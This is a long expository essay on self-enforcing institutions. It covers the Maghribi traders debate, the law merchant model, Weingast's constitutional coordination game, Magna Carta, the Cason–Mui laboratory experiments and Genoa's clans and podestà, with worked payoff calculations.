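Most of the evidence about the Maghribis comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a Fustat synagogue. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In their view, the Maghribis used the legal system to enforce agency agreements, and some traders also belonged to a network of trusted associates that had no clear membership and did not exclude others. They thought European merchants behaved in much the same way.

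One disputed example is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He complained in one letter that a fellow trader was ashamed to receive his letters, and in another that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him. Edwards and Ogilvie replied that his accusers had gone to a court of law. Greif answered that they had relied on a translation, and that the original word, *majlis*, meant any hall or courtyard where people gathered.

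In a messier case from around 1040, Yaʿqūb, a trader in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yaḥyā of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. Yaʿqūb appealed to the Jewish court several times without result, and threatened to tell Jewish communities in east and west about Yaḥyā's conduct. Yaḥyā complained that people who owed him money were conspiring to keep it from him. Edwards and Ogilvie object that this money belonged to his father's estate, and see the case as evidence of a working legal system. Greif replies that Yaḥyā was answerable for his father's debts and that the court had not made him pay. Only the boycott seems to have hurt Yaḥyā, even though a court was also involved.

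Greif also counted lawsuits and found that all of Edwards and Ogilvie's references lead back to at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agency, all in Jewish courts. One lawsuit, from 1085, appears 13 times in their footnotes. His counts from the wider collections are as follows.

| Documents | What Greif found |
|---|---|
| 745 documents in the main published collection | 29 come from courts and 12 of those concern trade. Three record agency disputes, and three more are deeds that may stem from such disputes. |
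| About 35 legal documents on partnerships in long-distance trade | At most 3 trade disputes, none of them clearly about agency |
| 70 legal documents on other partnerships | 22 disputes |
| Court cases over the estates of agents who died abroad | 13, against at most 6 agency disputes |

By these figures, court papers on agency disputes make up at most 0.8% of the main collection. Few lawsuits do not necessarily mean weak courts, as Greif says, because a court that deterred all cheating would also hear few cases. A boycott that deterred cheating would leave few traces for the same reason. The partnership documents are more useful because they show that people did go to court over local business. Disputes appear in 31% of the local documents and at most 9% of the long-distance ones.

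Other evidence also suggests that the courts did little to control overseas agents. The Jewish court awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. The plaintiff of 1085 had waited about ten years for his partner's accounts. Greif (2008), in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, had already pointed out that many of the court cases in an early version of his critics' paper were compulsory proceedings to settle dead traders' estates.

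Edwards and Ogilvie object that the Geniza may under-represent lawsuits, because Muslim courts used Arabic script and the custom of preserving papers applied to Hebrew. Greif replies that many Arabic legal papers ended up in the Geniza anyway, and that Jews took most civil cases to Jewish courts.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie claimed that the Maghribis used the courts widely, but in the published article they held that nobody could sensibly judge how important the courts were. Greif has always accepted that the Maghribis went to court for some purposes, and he allows that the group within which reputations mattered may have included other Arab Jewish traders.

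The Geniza letters provide good evidence that a suspected cheater could lose business with people he had never cheated. They also make it unlikely that courts settled many quarrels with overseas agents. The evidence that Europeans behaved differently is less convincing. Greif notes that about 15% of the content of the Geniza letters discusses other traders' behaviour, while none of the thousands of letters in one Genoese family's archive broadcasts the details of a deal to outsiders. But the Genoese letters date from the 16th century, some 500 years after the Geniza letters.

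### A judge without police

A boycott works only if traders know who has cheated. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a community whose traders lack this information. No two traders ever meet twice, and each knows only what happened in his own deals. Two honest partners earn 1 each, and two cheats earn 0 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, more than 1, and the victim makes a loss. Everybody cheats because nobody can find out how a partner behaved before.

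The community can also have a judge who keeps records but has no power to seize anything. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. Only a victim who paid for this query can appeal to the judge after the deal, and the appeal also has a cost. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheater to pay damages. If the cheater refuses, the judge records the debt, and later partners who ask about him will not trade honestly with him.

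In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns 7, a query costs 1/3, an appeal costs 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. The winner receives only half of what the loser pays, perhaps because the loser has to sell land to raise the money. Suppose the judge sets damages that cost the cheater 6 and bring the victim 3.

This system is easiest to check by working backward from the last step. A cheater who refuses to pay gives up all later deals. Each is worth 2/3 after the query fee, and together they are worth 6 today, so he is willing to pay 6 to keep them. The victim expects him to pay, and can therefore spend 3 on an appeal to recover 3. A trader tempted to cheat expects the appeal. He would gain 6 by cheating (7 instead of 1) and then lose 6, so he may as well be honest. A trader pays for the query because without it he could not appeal, and his partner, knowing this, would cheat him.

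Each party except the one paying for the query just breaks even. If traders were more patient, the judge could raise the damages and give them all a clear reason to comply.

A trader who checks on his partner helps deter cheating against everybody, but he would normally leave that work to others. The query solves this problem, which gossip does not, because only traders who make a query gain the right to appeal to the judge. If the system works, nobody cheats and nobody appeals, and in this example the traders keep spending a third of their profits to consult records that are always clean.

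The judge needs a reason to be honest too. Milgrom and colleagues analysed a judge who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest trader pays him a bribe. Suppose traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand before every later deal. A trader who gives in then has no future profits to protect, so he would do best to cheat his partner at once and never pay the damages. Refusing costs him only one missed deal. The judge loses his fee for that deal, so he gains nothing from the threat. For this to work in the example, traders must be slightly more patient, with a discount factor of about 0.91.

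A trader with an unpaid judgment might instead bribe the judge to hide it. He could then cheat his next partner, ignore the new judgment too, and share the profit with the judge. The partner cannot tell in advance that the judge is lying. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and did not solve it. So the model does not fully answer Hurwicz's question about who guards the guardians.

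### Who ran the fairs?

Milgrom and colleagues based their model partly on the Champagne fairs and partly on the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that they believed private judges had applied across medieval Europe. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs' success and decline depended on public authorities' policies. Naked Capitalism's *medieval champagne fairs lessons for development* (2015), a summary of this research, says that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges.

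Legal scholars have raised similar doubts about the law merchant elsewhere. Stephen Sachs studied the English fair of St Ives, where the court belonged to an abbot, and concluded that modern writers had greatly exaggerated the merchants' independence from local authority. Emily Kadens has argued that commercial customs varied too much between places to form a single law. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) cites her earlier work on how rulers competed for merchants by offering safe-conducts, trading rights and exemptions from ordinary laws.

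These findings seriously weaken the claim that medieval trade revived without help from public authorities. They weaken the model less, because its mathematics doesn't require the judge to be a private person. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledged that a judge might be a local official, and that the lord of the fairs could appoint judges and tax the transactions they registered. They also described fairs that controlled entry and locked up merchants caught cheating. Traders at these fairs did not have to query a judge, since anyone admitted was presumably in good standing.

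Even a public court in Champagne could not seize goods once a merchant had taken them home, but the authorities could bar him from future fairs. The model explains why that threat might have been enough to make him pay, but it does not establish whether merchants usually paid for this reason.

### How far news has to travel

A short calculation shows how much a community needs to know. Keep the payoffs of the law merchant model but remove the judge, and suppose that each later partner has heard about a cheater with probability *p*. Those who have heard refuse to deal with him, and he cheats the rest. Honesty is at least as good when

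$$1 \ge \alpha(1-\delta p), \quad\text{so}\quad p \ge \frac{1 - 1/\alpha}{\delta}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, deterring a trader from cheating requires that 56% of his later partners have heard about it if cheating earns 2, and 95% if it earns 7. If a victim can warn only a fixed number of people, and they don't pass the warning on, doubling the size of the community halves *p*, the share of later partners who have heard. Gossip therefore works best in small or talkative groups, and for deals in which there isn't too much to steal. The Maghribi network was fairly large, since its two leading merchants had more than 550 associates between them, but its members wrote about one another constantly.

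Central records can serve a much larger group, as long as everyone consults the same ones. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a small rival fair and then return to Champagne with his rights intact. They see this as an advantage for Champagne, but it also means a boycott fails if the cheater has somewhere else to trade. They admit their model does not explain how news of a merchant's dishonesty passed between trading centres.

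State courts can reduce the need for this information because they can seize property, so enforcement doesn't depend on every trader knowing whom to avoid. Milgrom and colleagues think this advantage, which grew with the volume of trade, helps explain why states eventually took over enforcement. In their view, states made honest trade easier to enforce, but traders could already enforce it without them.

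In practice, community and court enforcement often worked together. Greif describes how Jewish courts made boycotts easier to organise by publicising cheating, helping to define it and registering agreements. Masten and Prüfer compare courts and communities in a model where people hear more about those who are similar or close to them. A community can take away at most the value of a cheater's future trade, while a court can impose heavier penalties but is less able to tell what happened. Each therefore supports deals that the other cannot, and the threat of a bad reputation widens the range of deals people can safely make under a court.

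Adding a court to a community that already polices itself weakens the community's own sanctions. Some traders who would have shunned a known cheater will now deal with him because the court protects them, so a bad reputation hurts him less. Masten and Prüfer suggest that safer and cheaper shipping first favoured community enforcement in Europe and later undermined it, by changing what merchants traded and with whom. In China and India over the same period, state courts did not displace community enforcement, even though governments there were comparatively strong.

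## Why would a government obey its own constitution?

Foreign merchants could punish a ruler by taking their trade elsewhere, but most of his own subjects can't leave. He can cheat them this year and still tax them the next, and he controls the courts they would complain to. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, therefore think that the threat of losing future dealings, which can keep private traders honest, does little to make a ruler keep his promises to his subjects. His subjects can still threaten to rebel, but a ruler can usually defeat a rebellion that only some of them join, so nobody wants to start one without knowing that others will follow.

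In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) modelled the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination game among the citizens. In his game, a ruler can take from one group of citizens and share the proceeds with another.

### Buying off one group

A ruler governs two groups, A and B. He can respect the rights of both, rob one or rob both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist, and the robbery fails only if both do. The payoffs below come from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which tested Weingast's game in the laboratory. Each cell lists the payoffs of the ruler, A and B, in that order.

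| | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruler respects both** | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Ruler robs A, pays B** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Ruler robs both** | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

A group loses 6 when the ruler robs it. Half of that is wasted, so the ruler gains 3 from each group he robs. If he robs only A, he gives 1 of the 3 to B. A group loses 1 by resisting, whether or not it succeeds.

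Suppose the ruler and the two groups play only once. If the ruler robs both groups, each group gets 7 if both resist and 2 if neither does. Both outcomes are equilibria, and a group should resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. Robbing both groups is therefore risky for the ruler. Robbing only A is safe, because B gets 9 by standing aside and at most 8 by resisting. A foresees this, so it does not resist alone. The ruler then gets 8, compared with 6 for robbing neither group, although the three parties' combined payoff falls from 22 to 19.

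If the game goes on indefinitely, the groups can do better. In Weingast's solution, each group resists every robbery, whoever the victim is, as long as the other has always done the same. Once either group stands aside, neither resists again and the ruler robs both in every period. Suppose he now robs A and offers B a share. B can resist, for 7 today and 8 in each later period, or stand aside, for 9 today and 2 in each later period. With a discount factor of δ, resisting is at least as good when

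$$7 + \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 9 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The ruler expects both groups to resist, which would leave him with 0, so he robs nobody and they never have to do it.

Like the grim strategy, this punishment hurts A as much as B, so A has good reason to forgive. Farrell and Maskin's remedy works here too if A takes a share while the ruler robs B. B loses as much as before, so the threshold is still 1/4, but A now gets 9 in each period.

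Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can make threats of his own. He can offer to keep robbing A and paying B, and threaten to turn on B if it ever resists. If B believes him, it expects 9 in every period from siding with him, which is more than the 8 it would get under a ruler who respected everyone. B therefore won't resist, however patient it is, and robbing A forever is also an equilibrium. Weingast's solution works only if B thinks that a ruler who robs A today may rob B tomorrow.

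A leader needs active supporters to win power and is tempted to cheat them once he has it. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that he can recruit more of them by giving them a court or council where they can act together to remove him if he cheats one of them. This basic constitutional bargain is between a leader and his supporters, and it need not protect anyone else. It could even make other people less safe, because a ruler whose supporters trust him can rob the rest with less risk.

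Weingast's example is England before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the political strongholds of the Whigs, who wanted tighter limits on the crown, and the Tories supported him. His successor, James II, then used similar methods against the Tories, and they joined the Whigs in driving him out. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed the royal acts that both parties would treat as breaches from then on.

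### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

In the game, both groups can see when the ruler has robbed someone, but real rulers claim to be dealing with an emergency or punishing traitors, and a group that profits from the robbery will be inclined to believe them. A written constitution can help by naming forbidden acts publicly and in advance. When the ruler commits one, A knows that B has recognised the breach, and B knows that A knows this. The constitution then serves as a focal point, something that stands out enough for people to coordinate on it.

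The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) that elections can do the same job. Citizens see only part of what a government does, so many may be unhappy with it without knowing how many others are. But everybody notices a cancelled election on the same day. If citizens expect one another to protest when a government cancels an election or refuses to leave after losing one, the government will prefer to hold the election and accept the result. Fearon recognised that this threat alone does not prevent subtle fraud, because most citizens can't see the fraud.

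Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to law in general. They ask how a legal order could work if ordinary people did all the punishing, much as Greif's Maghribi traders did through boycotts. They propose an institution that classifies conduct as punishable or not but cannot punish anyone itself. Unlike a custom, this classification can be changed deliberately. If the institution announces a new rule and people adjust whom they punish, behaviour will change too.

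In this account, people help punish wrongs done to others to preserve an arrangement that protects them too, so the rules must serve them well enough to be worth the effort. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the arrangement can last only if the law has certain qualities, including stability, openness, universality and clarity. These qualities, which people usually admire for moral reasons, have a practical use here, because someone whom the law doesn't protect, or who can't tell what it forbids, has little reason to help enforce it.

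The people who need to coordinate may also work for the government. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) notes that a ruler's order to shoot protesters has no effect if the soldiers won't carry it out. In their model, officials choose how much effort to put into an illegal order, knowing that a later government may punish them for it. The more effort they all put in, the more likely the ruler is to stay in power and the less likely each official is to be punished.

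Suppose an officer who obeys the ruler gains 2 but loses 10 if the ruler falls. If nearly all the officers obey, the ruler has a 10% chance of falling, so each expects to lose 1 and obeys. If most of them stall, the chance rises to 50%, so each expects to lose 5 by obeying and stalls too. Both outcomes are equilibria. Dragu and Polborn suggest that a well-known human rights law can lead officers to stall by changing what they expect their colleagues to do. This works only if officers face some prospect of punishment, though the punishment may come late. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, but courts in Chile and Argentina convicted hundreds of officials more than 20 years after military rule ended.

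### What the losers stand to lose

Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, developed these ideas into a theory of why some constitutions survive. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, restate the conditions for survival. A constitution must lower the stakes of politics for both ordinary citizens and elites, create focal points that help citizens act together against officials who overstep, and adapt as circumstances change.

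The requirement to lower the stakes, which Weingast calls the limit condition, concerns people who have just lost power or fear that they will. A simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose a party has lost an election and could fight to stay in office. Holding office is worth *W* and being out of office is worth *L*. Fighting costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*. The party accepts defeat if

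$$L \ge pW + (1-p)L - C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad W - L \le \frac{C}{p}.$$

If fighting takes 20 from the party's payoff and succeeds half the time, the party will step down as long as its payoff out of office, *L*, is no more than 40 below its payoff in office. The gap may be much larger if the winners can jail its leaders and take its members' land. A constitution that rules out such acts raises *L*, as long as people expect it to hold. Jacobi and colleagues examine one such provision, the US Constitution's requirement that the government pay compensation when it takes private property. A fair chance of winning the next election also raises *L*.

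The formula also shows why unequal power causes trouble. A party with a 90% chance of winning a fight will step down only if it loses no more than about 22 by leaving office. One of the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution in Grossman's *Constitution or Conflict?* (2002) is that no party has a big advantage in civil conflict. If one party does have that advantage, the constitution may have to treat it unusually well. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) studies the rules that shield powerful minorities from the majority in new democracies. In Chile, the 1980 constitution written by General Pinochet's regime reserved Senate seats for appointees and gave the armed forces considerable independence. Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990, but the appointed senators stayed until 2006.

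### Two versions of Magna Carta

In 1215, English barons who had seized London made King John accept a charter limiting his powers. Three months later the two sides were at war again. John died in 1216, and the government of his son, Henry III, reissued the charter with changes that year and again in 1217. Henry issued the final version in 1225, and later kings confirmed it.

Leeson and Suarez test the theory on the two versions. They check whether each one set clear, public limits on the ruler and benefited both him and the people he bargained with. They also ask whether it served every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

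The 1215 charter did well on the last of these, since it made promises to the barons, the Church, the knights and the towns, and many of its chapters protected all free men. Its limits on the king were less clear. John promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests, but the charter did not list them. He also promised to give back property he had taken unjustly, but left a court of 25 barons to decide what that covered. Most people could not check the text, because copies reached only a handful of communities.

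John also gained very little. The rebels chose the 25 barons, who could seize the king's own property if they found that he had broken the charter. This was formally the charter's strongest enforcement clause, but it made the charter harder to enforce. A king who had to obey the barons had little power left to lose, so John preferred to risk another war.

The later versions dropped the court and the promise to return property. A separate Charter of the Forest set out the forest law in 1217, and officials had the texts read aloud in the county courts. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his lands in France, and the barons agreed to pay for it if he reissued both charters under his own seal.

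This history fits the theory well, but Leeson and Suarez knew the outcome when they judged which conditions each version of the charter had met. Much else also changed between 1215 and 1225. A nine-year-old had replaced a hated king, and the rebels were close to defeat when they settled in 1217. Leeson and Suarez answer one rival explanation, that the charter held because William Marshal, a nobleman governing for the young king, favoured his own class. They point out that Marshal's versions removed the clauses that had helped the nobles most.

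The deal over taxes is harder to reconcile with Leeson and Suarez's account. Henry needed money from the barons, and they could refuse it the next time if he broke his word. Leeson and Suarez had set aside this kind of threat, the loss of future dealings, as a weak restraint on rulers. The charter also did not keep the peace permanently, and Henry was at war with his barons again in 1264.

Another case in their account also closely matches Weingast's game. In 1201 John confirmed a charter that allowed England's Jews to hold land from the king, own goods and move freely about the kingdom. Edward I expelled them in 1290 at the request of the barons, who consented to a new tax in return. No group with the power to resist the king stood to lose by the expulsion. Leeson and Suarez even see the bargain as a sign that Magna Carta was working, because the king had needed the barons' consent to tax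 them.

### Resistance in the laboratory

Cason and Mui's experiments involved 522 students in Australia and the United States. One student in each group of three played the ruler and the other two played the citizen groups. The instructions used neutral language, so "Person 1" chose a square on a grid and the other two chose X or Y. Some students changed groups every period. Others stayed in the same group for 50 periods, for eight periods, or until the roll of an eight-sided die ended the match. In half of the designs, the two citizens could privately tell each other what they intended to choose, but they didn't have to stick to it.

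Rulers soon learned not to rob both citizens. In the first ten periods, both victims resisted such attempts 69% of the time, and after that about 95% of robberies had only one victim. The table covers the periods after the first 20. Joint resistance means that both citizens resisted a robbery of one of them.

| Length of each match | Rulers robbed someone: no messages | With messages | Joint resistance: no messages | With messages |
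|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 8 periods | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until a die ended it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 periods | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition helped much less than Weingast's solution suggests. When a die decided the end of the match, each period had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, which works like a discount factor of 0.875, far above the required 1/4. Yet without messages, the rulers still robbed someone 88% of the time, and the difference from the rate in one-period matches was not statistically significant.

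Fear of the ruler's revenge partly explains why favoured citizens seldom resist. Cason and Mui looked at eight-period matches in which robbery had become routine. In nine of them, the favoured citizen had resisted alone at the start, and in eight of those nine the ruler targeted that citizen next. They then ran a version that shuffled the citizens' labels every period, so the ruler could not tell who had resisted. Favoured citizens now resisted 30% of the time instead of 13%, and joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%.

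Communication helped mainly when the favoured citizen promised to resist. When both citizens said they would resist, both did in 48% to 70% of cases, depending on the design. When only the victim said so, both resisted in 1% to 4% of cases. The other citizen learns very little from a victim's promise, since victims have an obvious reason to want resistance.

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that privacy also mattered, because rulers who could read the messages used them to choose their victims. In their one-period games, communication raised the share without any robbery from 7% to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether the citizens talked before or after the ruler moved. Communication also reduced robbery in a later experiment by Rigdon and Smith.

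Open conversation worked better than a choice between two signals. Cason and Mui (2015) report in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* that joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when citizens could write what they liked. They also ran a version in which a small team made each player's decisions. Teams robbed and resisted at the same rates as individuals, and communication could again help deter robbery.

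In a one-period game, a favoured citizen who cares only about money should never resist, whatever anyone has promised. Some did resist, and Cason and Mui explain this by proposing that some people dislike seeing the ruler profit from robbery. Messages helped such people find each other. The experiments therefore support Weingast's claim that resistance depends on coordination, but suggest that it also depends on some people caring about more than their own payoff. Participants typically earned the equivalent of $25 to $45 and risked only a small part of it by resisting, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people would do when facing an army.

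### Prediction, legitimacy and power

The theory has so many equilibria that one can fit it to almost any history. One can say that citizens coordinated whenever a government obeyed its constitution and failed to coordinate whenever it didn't. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they cannot yet say how to build a legal order where none exists. The conditions for survival make the theory easier to test, because a researcher could judge how clear and inclusive a constitution is before knowing how long it lasts. But Leeson and Suarez applied them to a famous case whose outcome was already known, as did Mittal and Weingast, who conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except over slavery. The experiments provide stronger evidence because the experimenters changed one condition at a time.

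Another objection is that people obey constitutions because they think them right. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that an agreement resting only on a balance of interests will fail when the balance shifts. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whom Hadfield and Weingast cite, found that people are more likely to comply with rules they believe treat them fairly.

Weingast's game can include such motives. If letting the ruler rob A troubles B enough to outweigh a payoff of 2, B will join A in resisting even when they play only once. But the game does not explain where such feelings come from, or why they are common in some countries and rare in others. Hadfield and Weingast make a similar complaint about theories that assume people prefer to obey the law.

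Habit is harder to separate from self-enforcement. When a constitution works, citizens don't need to resist, so a government that obeys because it fears them looks much like one that obeys out of habit. If citizens lost the ability to coordinate, for instance because the government had learned to read their messages, the government that feared them would soon start to break the rules, but the one acting out of habit might keep obeying them.

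The theory takes unequal power into account, and it implies, uncomfortably, that a constitution needs the support of groups that could overthrow it but can survive while mistreating everyone else. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) accept much of this in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*. They are responding to critics who want to remove the parts of the US Constitution that let minorities block the majority. They argue that making a government more responsive to majorities also raises the stakes of losing, which makes powerful groups more willing to act outside the constitution. They therefore advise supporters of majority rule to keep the protections for groups that could disrupt the system.

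This argument can justify special treatment for any group that can credibly threaten to cause trouble, which gives groups an incentive to look dangerous. A rule that protects one side may also raise the stakes for the other by making it feel that it can never govern. Deciding which rules lower the stakes overall requires judging who could disrupt the system and how much each side fears the other, and people who disagree about politics will usually disagree about that too.

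Weingast's game helps explain why governments that want to escape their constitutions often move in small steps. Each group loses 1 by resisting. If the ruler takes only 0.9 from A, A keeps 7.1, which is more than the 7 it would have after defeating him. A will therefore resist only if it expects him to take more later, and it needs B to expect the same. The subtle fraud that worried Fearon is one such step. A clear rule, such as a fixed election date or a two-term limit, makes it easier for both groups to treat the first small breach as a warning.

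South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, instead took a very large step when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Crowds gathered at the National Assembly, and within hours 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's own party, which had the most to gain from standing aside. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The soldiers may have thought the orders were wrong or feared prosecution. They had some reason to fear it, since South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 over the 1979 coup and the 1980 killings at Gwangju.

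## Why do some self-enforcing institutions last while others undo themselves?

If every party to an institution does best by complying, nobody inside it has a reason to change anything. An outside event, such as a war or an invention, can still end the institution. But the event alone doesn't always explain the collapse, because some self-enforcing institutions collapse after shocks they would once have survived easily. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) traces this to an institution's effects on its own surroundings.

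An equilibrium holds for a range of conditions. Game theorists usually treat those conditions, such as the parties' wealth, weapons and loyalties, as parameters, meaning that something outside the institution fixes them. Greif and Laitin point out that the institution itself may slowly alter some of them. They call a condition of this kind a quasi-parameter. It looks fixed in the short run, but the institution gradually changes it. (Growing computing power, which could make a limit on AI easier to break, would mostly be an ordinary parameter, because it grows with or without the limit.)

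An institution is self-reinforcing if its effects widen the range of conditions under which people comply, and self-undermining if they narrow it. An institution can reinforce itself even as it becomes less beneficial. In Greif and Laitin's example, state pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children. The share of old people then grows, which lowers the payments each person can expect but raises political support for pensions.

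People often carry on as before while the range of conditions that can sustain an institution narrows. They can't see most of those conditions, so they judge the situation by how others behave, and others are behaving as usual. Even those who notice a change may not know what everyone else would do instead. An institution can therefore weaken for decades and then collapse suddenly.

### A worked example

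Take the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma again, with 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting and, at first, 5 for cheating a cooperator. Both parties play the grim strategy. Now suppose that cooperation makes them richer, so that each period of it adds 0.5 to what a cheater could take. If *T* is the payoff for cheating, complying is at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-3}{T-1}.$$

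| Periods of cooperation so far | Payoff for cheating | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 11.5 | 0.81 |

Parties with a discount factor of 0.8 cooperate for 13 periods and defect in the fourteenth. Their behaviour gives no warning, but the agreement becomes more fragile throughout. A drop in the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.7 would do no harm at the start but would end cooperation after eight periods.

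The opposite can also happen. If cooperation raised its own reward from 3 to 4 while the reward for cheating stayed at 5, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

So far, the parties have assumed in each period that the payoffs would not change. If they know that cooperation will end in the fourteenth period, they have no reason to cooperate in the thirteenth, and so on back to the first, as in any game with a known last period. In Greif and Laitin's own model, where the reward for cooperating shrinks, cooperation never starts if both parties foresee the decay. But Greif and Laitin note that real parties can also cooperate less, to slow the decay, or redesign the institution, and the Genoese did both.

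### Peace between armed clans

Shortly after 1096 the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. The city had no ruler, and two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, were strong enough to fight for control. Greif's *Building a State* models the peace between them as mutual deterrence. Each clan held back because an attack would use up resources and might fail, and because the winner would lose a partner in piracy.

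Trade put this peace at risk. Foreign rulers gave commercial privileges, such as lower customs duties, to cities whose navies they wanted on their side. Each new privilege made control of Genoa more valuable, so each clan had to spend more on deterring the other. Beyond a certain point, the extra spending exceeded what a clan gained from a new privilege, and the clan stopped helping to win more.

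Greif tests this by comparing Genoa with Pisa, which had at most 60% of Genoa's population. By 1154 Pisa had privileges from Byzantium to Spain, whereas Genoa had none that we know of in Byzantium, Egypt, Sicily or North Africa. A single clan dominated Pisa, so the city could pursue trade without upsetting a balance of power at home, while in Genoa clans were building fortified towers even in peacetime.

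In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with an army to regain control of northern Italy. Seizing Genoa became less attractive to the city's two rival clans, because the emperor might take it from the winner. Both clans provided consuls in the same year for the first time in 49 years, and by 1162 the city had privileges in all the main trading centres around the Mediterranean. Genoa's long-distance trade in its best year of the following decade was 14 times its 1155 level.

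In 1164 the Genoese had a fleet ready to help the emperor conquer Sicily, but he never came, because civil war had resumed in Germany and several Italian cities had formed a league against him. Genoa's clans started fighting each other that year, and most of the fighting took place in 1164–69 and 1189–94.

An example with invented numbers shows why the old peace did not return. Suppose an attack costs a clan 20 and succeeds half the time. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 40.

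| Year | Value of controlling Genoa | Loss of value due to the emperor | Prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1150 | 30 | 0 | 30 | Peace |
| 1160 | 60 | 30 | 30 | Peace |
| 1165 | 60 | 0 | 60 | War |

The outside threat was as weak in 1165 as in 1150, but the privileges won in between had doubled what a clan could gain by controlling Genoa. The clans could not easily give up those privileges, because ordinary Genoese profited from trade and would have sided against any clan that proposed it. This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence for Greif's account, since the same clans had kept the peace without an imperial threat only ten years earlier.

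### The hired governor

In 1194 Barbarossa's son, Henry VI, demanded Genoa's help in attacking Sicily. The Carmadinos withdrew from the commune and threatened to set up a rival one. Greif thinks they had learned from the collapse of 1164 not to rely on an outside threat to keep the peace. The emperor's agent then proposed that Genoa accept a podestà, a governor from outside the city, and both clans joined the campaign. When the first podestà died, the Genoese appointed the next one themselves, against the emperor's wishes.

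Genoa's podestà usually served for a year and brought his own soldiers and judges. He could have seized power or sold his help to one of the rival clans, so the Genoese kept him weaker than either clan. A clan that won with his help would never pay him more than the cost of fighting him, which was low because he was weak. He therefore did better to wait for his high salary, which came at the end of a successful term.

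The podestà could still deter one clan from attacking another, because he and the victim together could make the attack unprofitable. If the victim didn't fight, he would stand aside. He was an outsider, but not an external enforcer in the full sense, because he could punish one clan only with the other's help.

Other rules kept him from forming ties in the city. Representatives of its districts chose him. Neither he nor his close relatives could buy property there or marry, trade or socialise with the Genoese. When his term ended, he had to stay for 15 days while auditors examined his conduct, and then keep away for several years.

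For a long time this worked very well. Genoa's trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, twice the earlier rate, and by 1314 it was more than 46 times its level in 1160. But the podestà gave the clans no reason to disarm. His small force could decide a fight only if the clans were about equally strong, so a clan that fell behind was in danger. Each clan kept fortifying its houses, recruiting armed clients and teaching its members to avenge insults. The podestà would soon leave and had nothing to gain by changing this. Trade also kept raising the value of controlling the city, but the punishment a rebel clan could expect did not grow to match.

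The competing clans also created new rivals by paying for support among families outside the nobility, who grew rich enough to form their own armed factions. Groups of families merged into artificial clans with a shared surname, and about 30 of these dominated the city by the 15th century.

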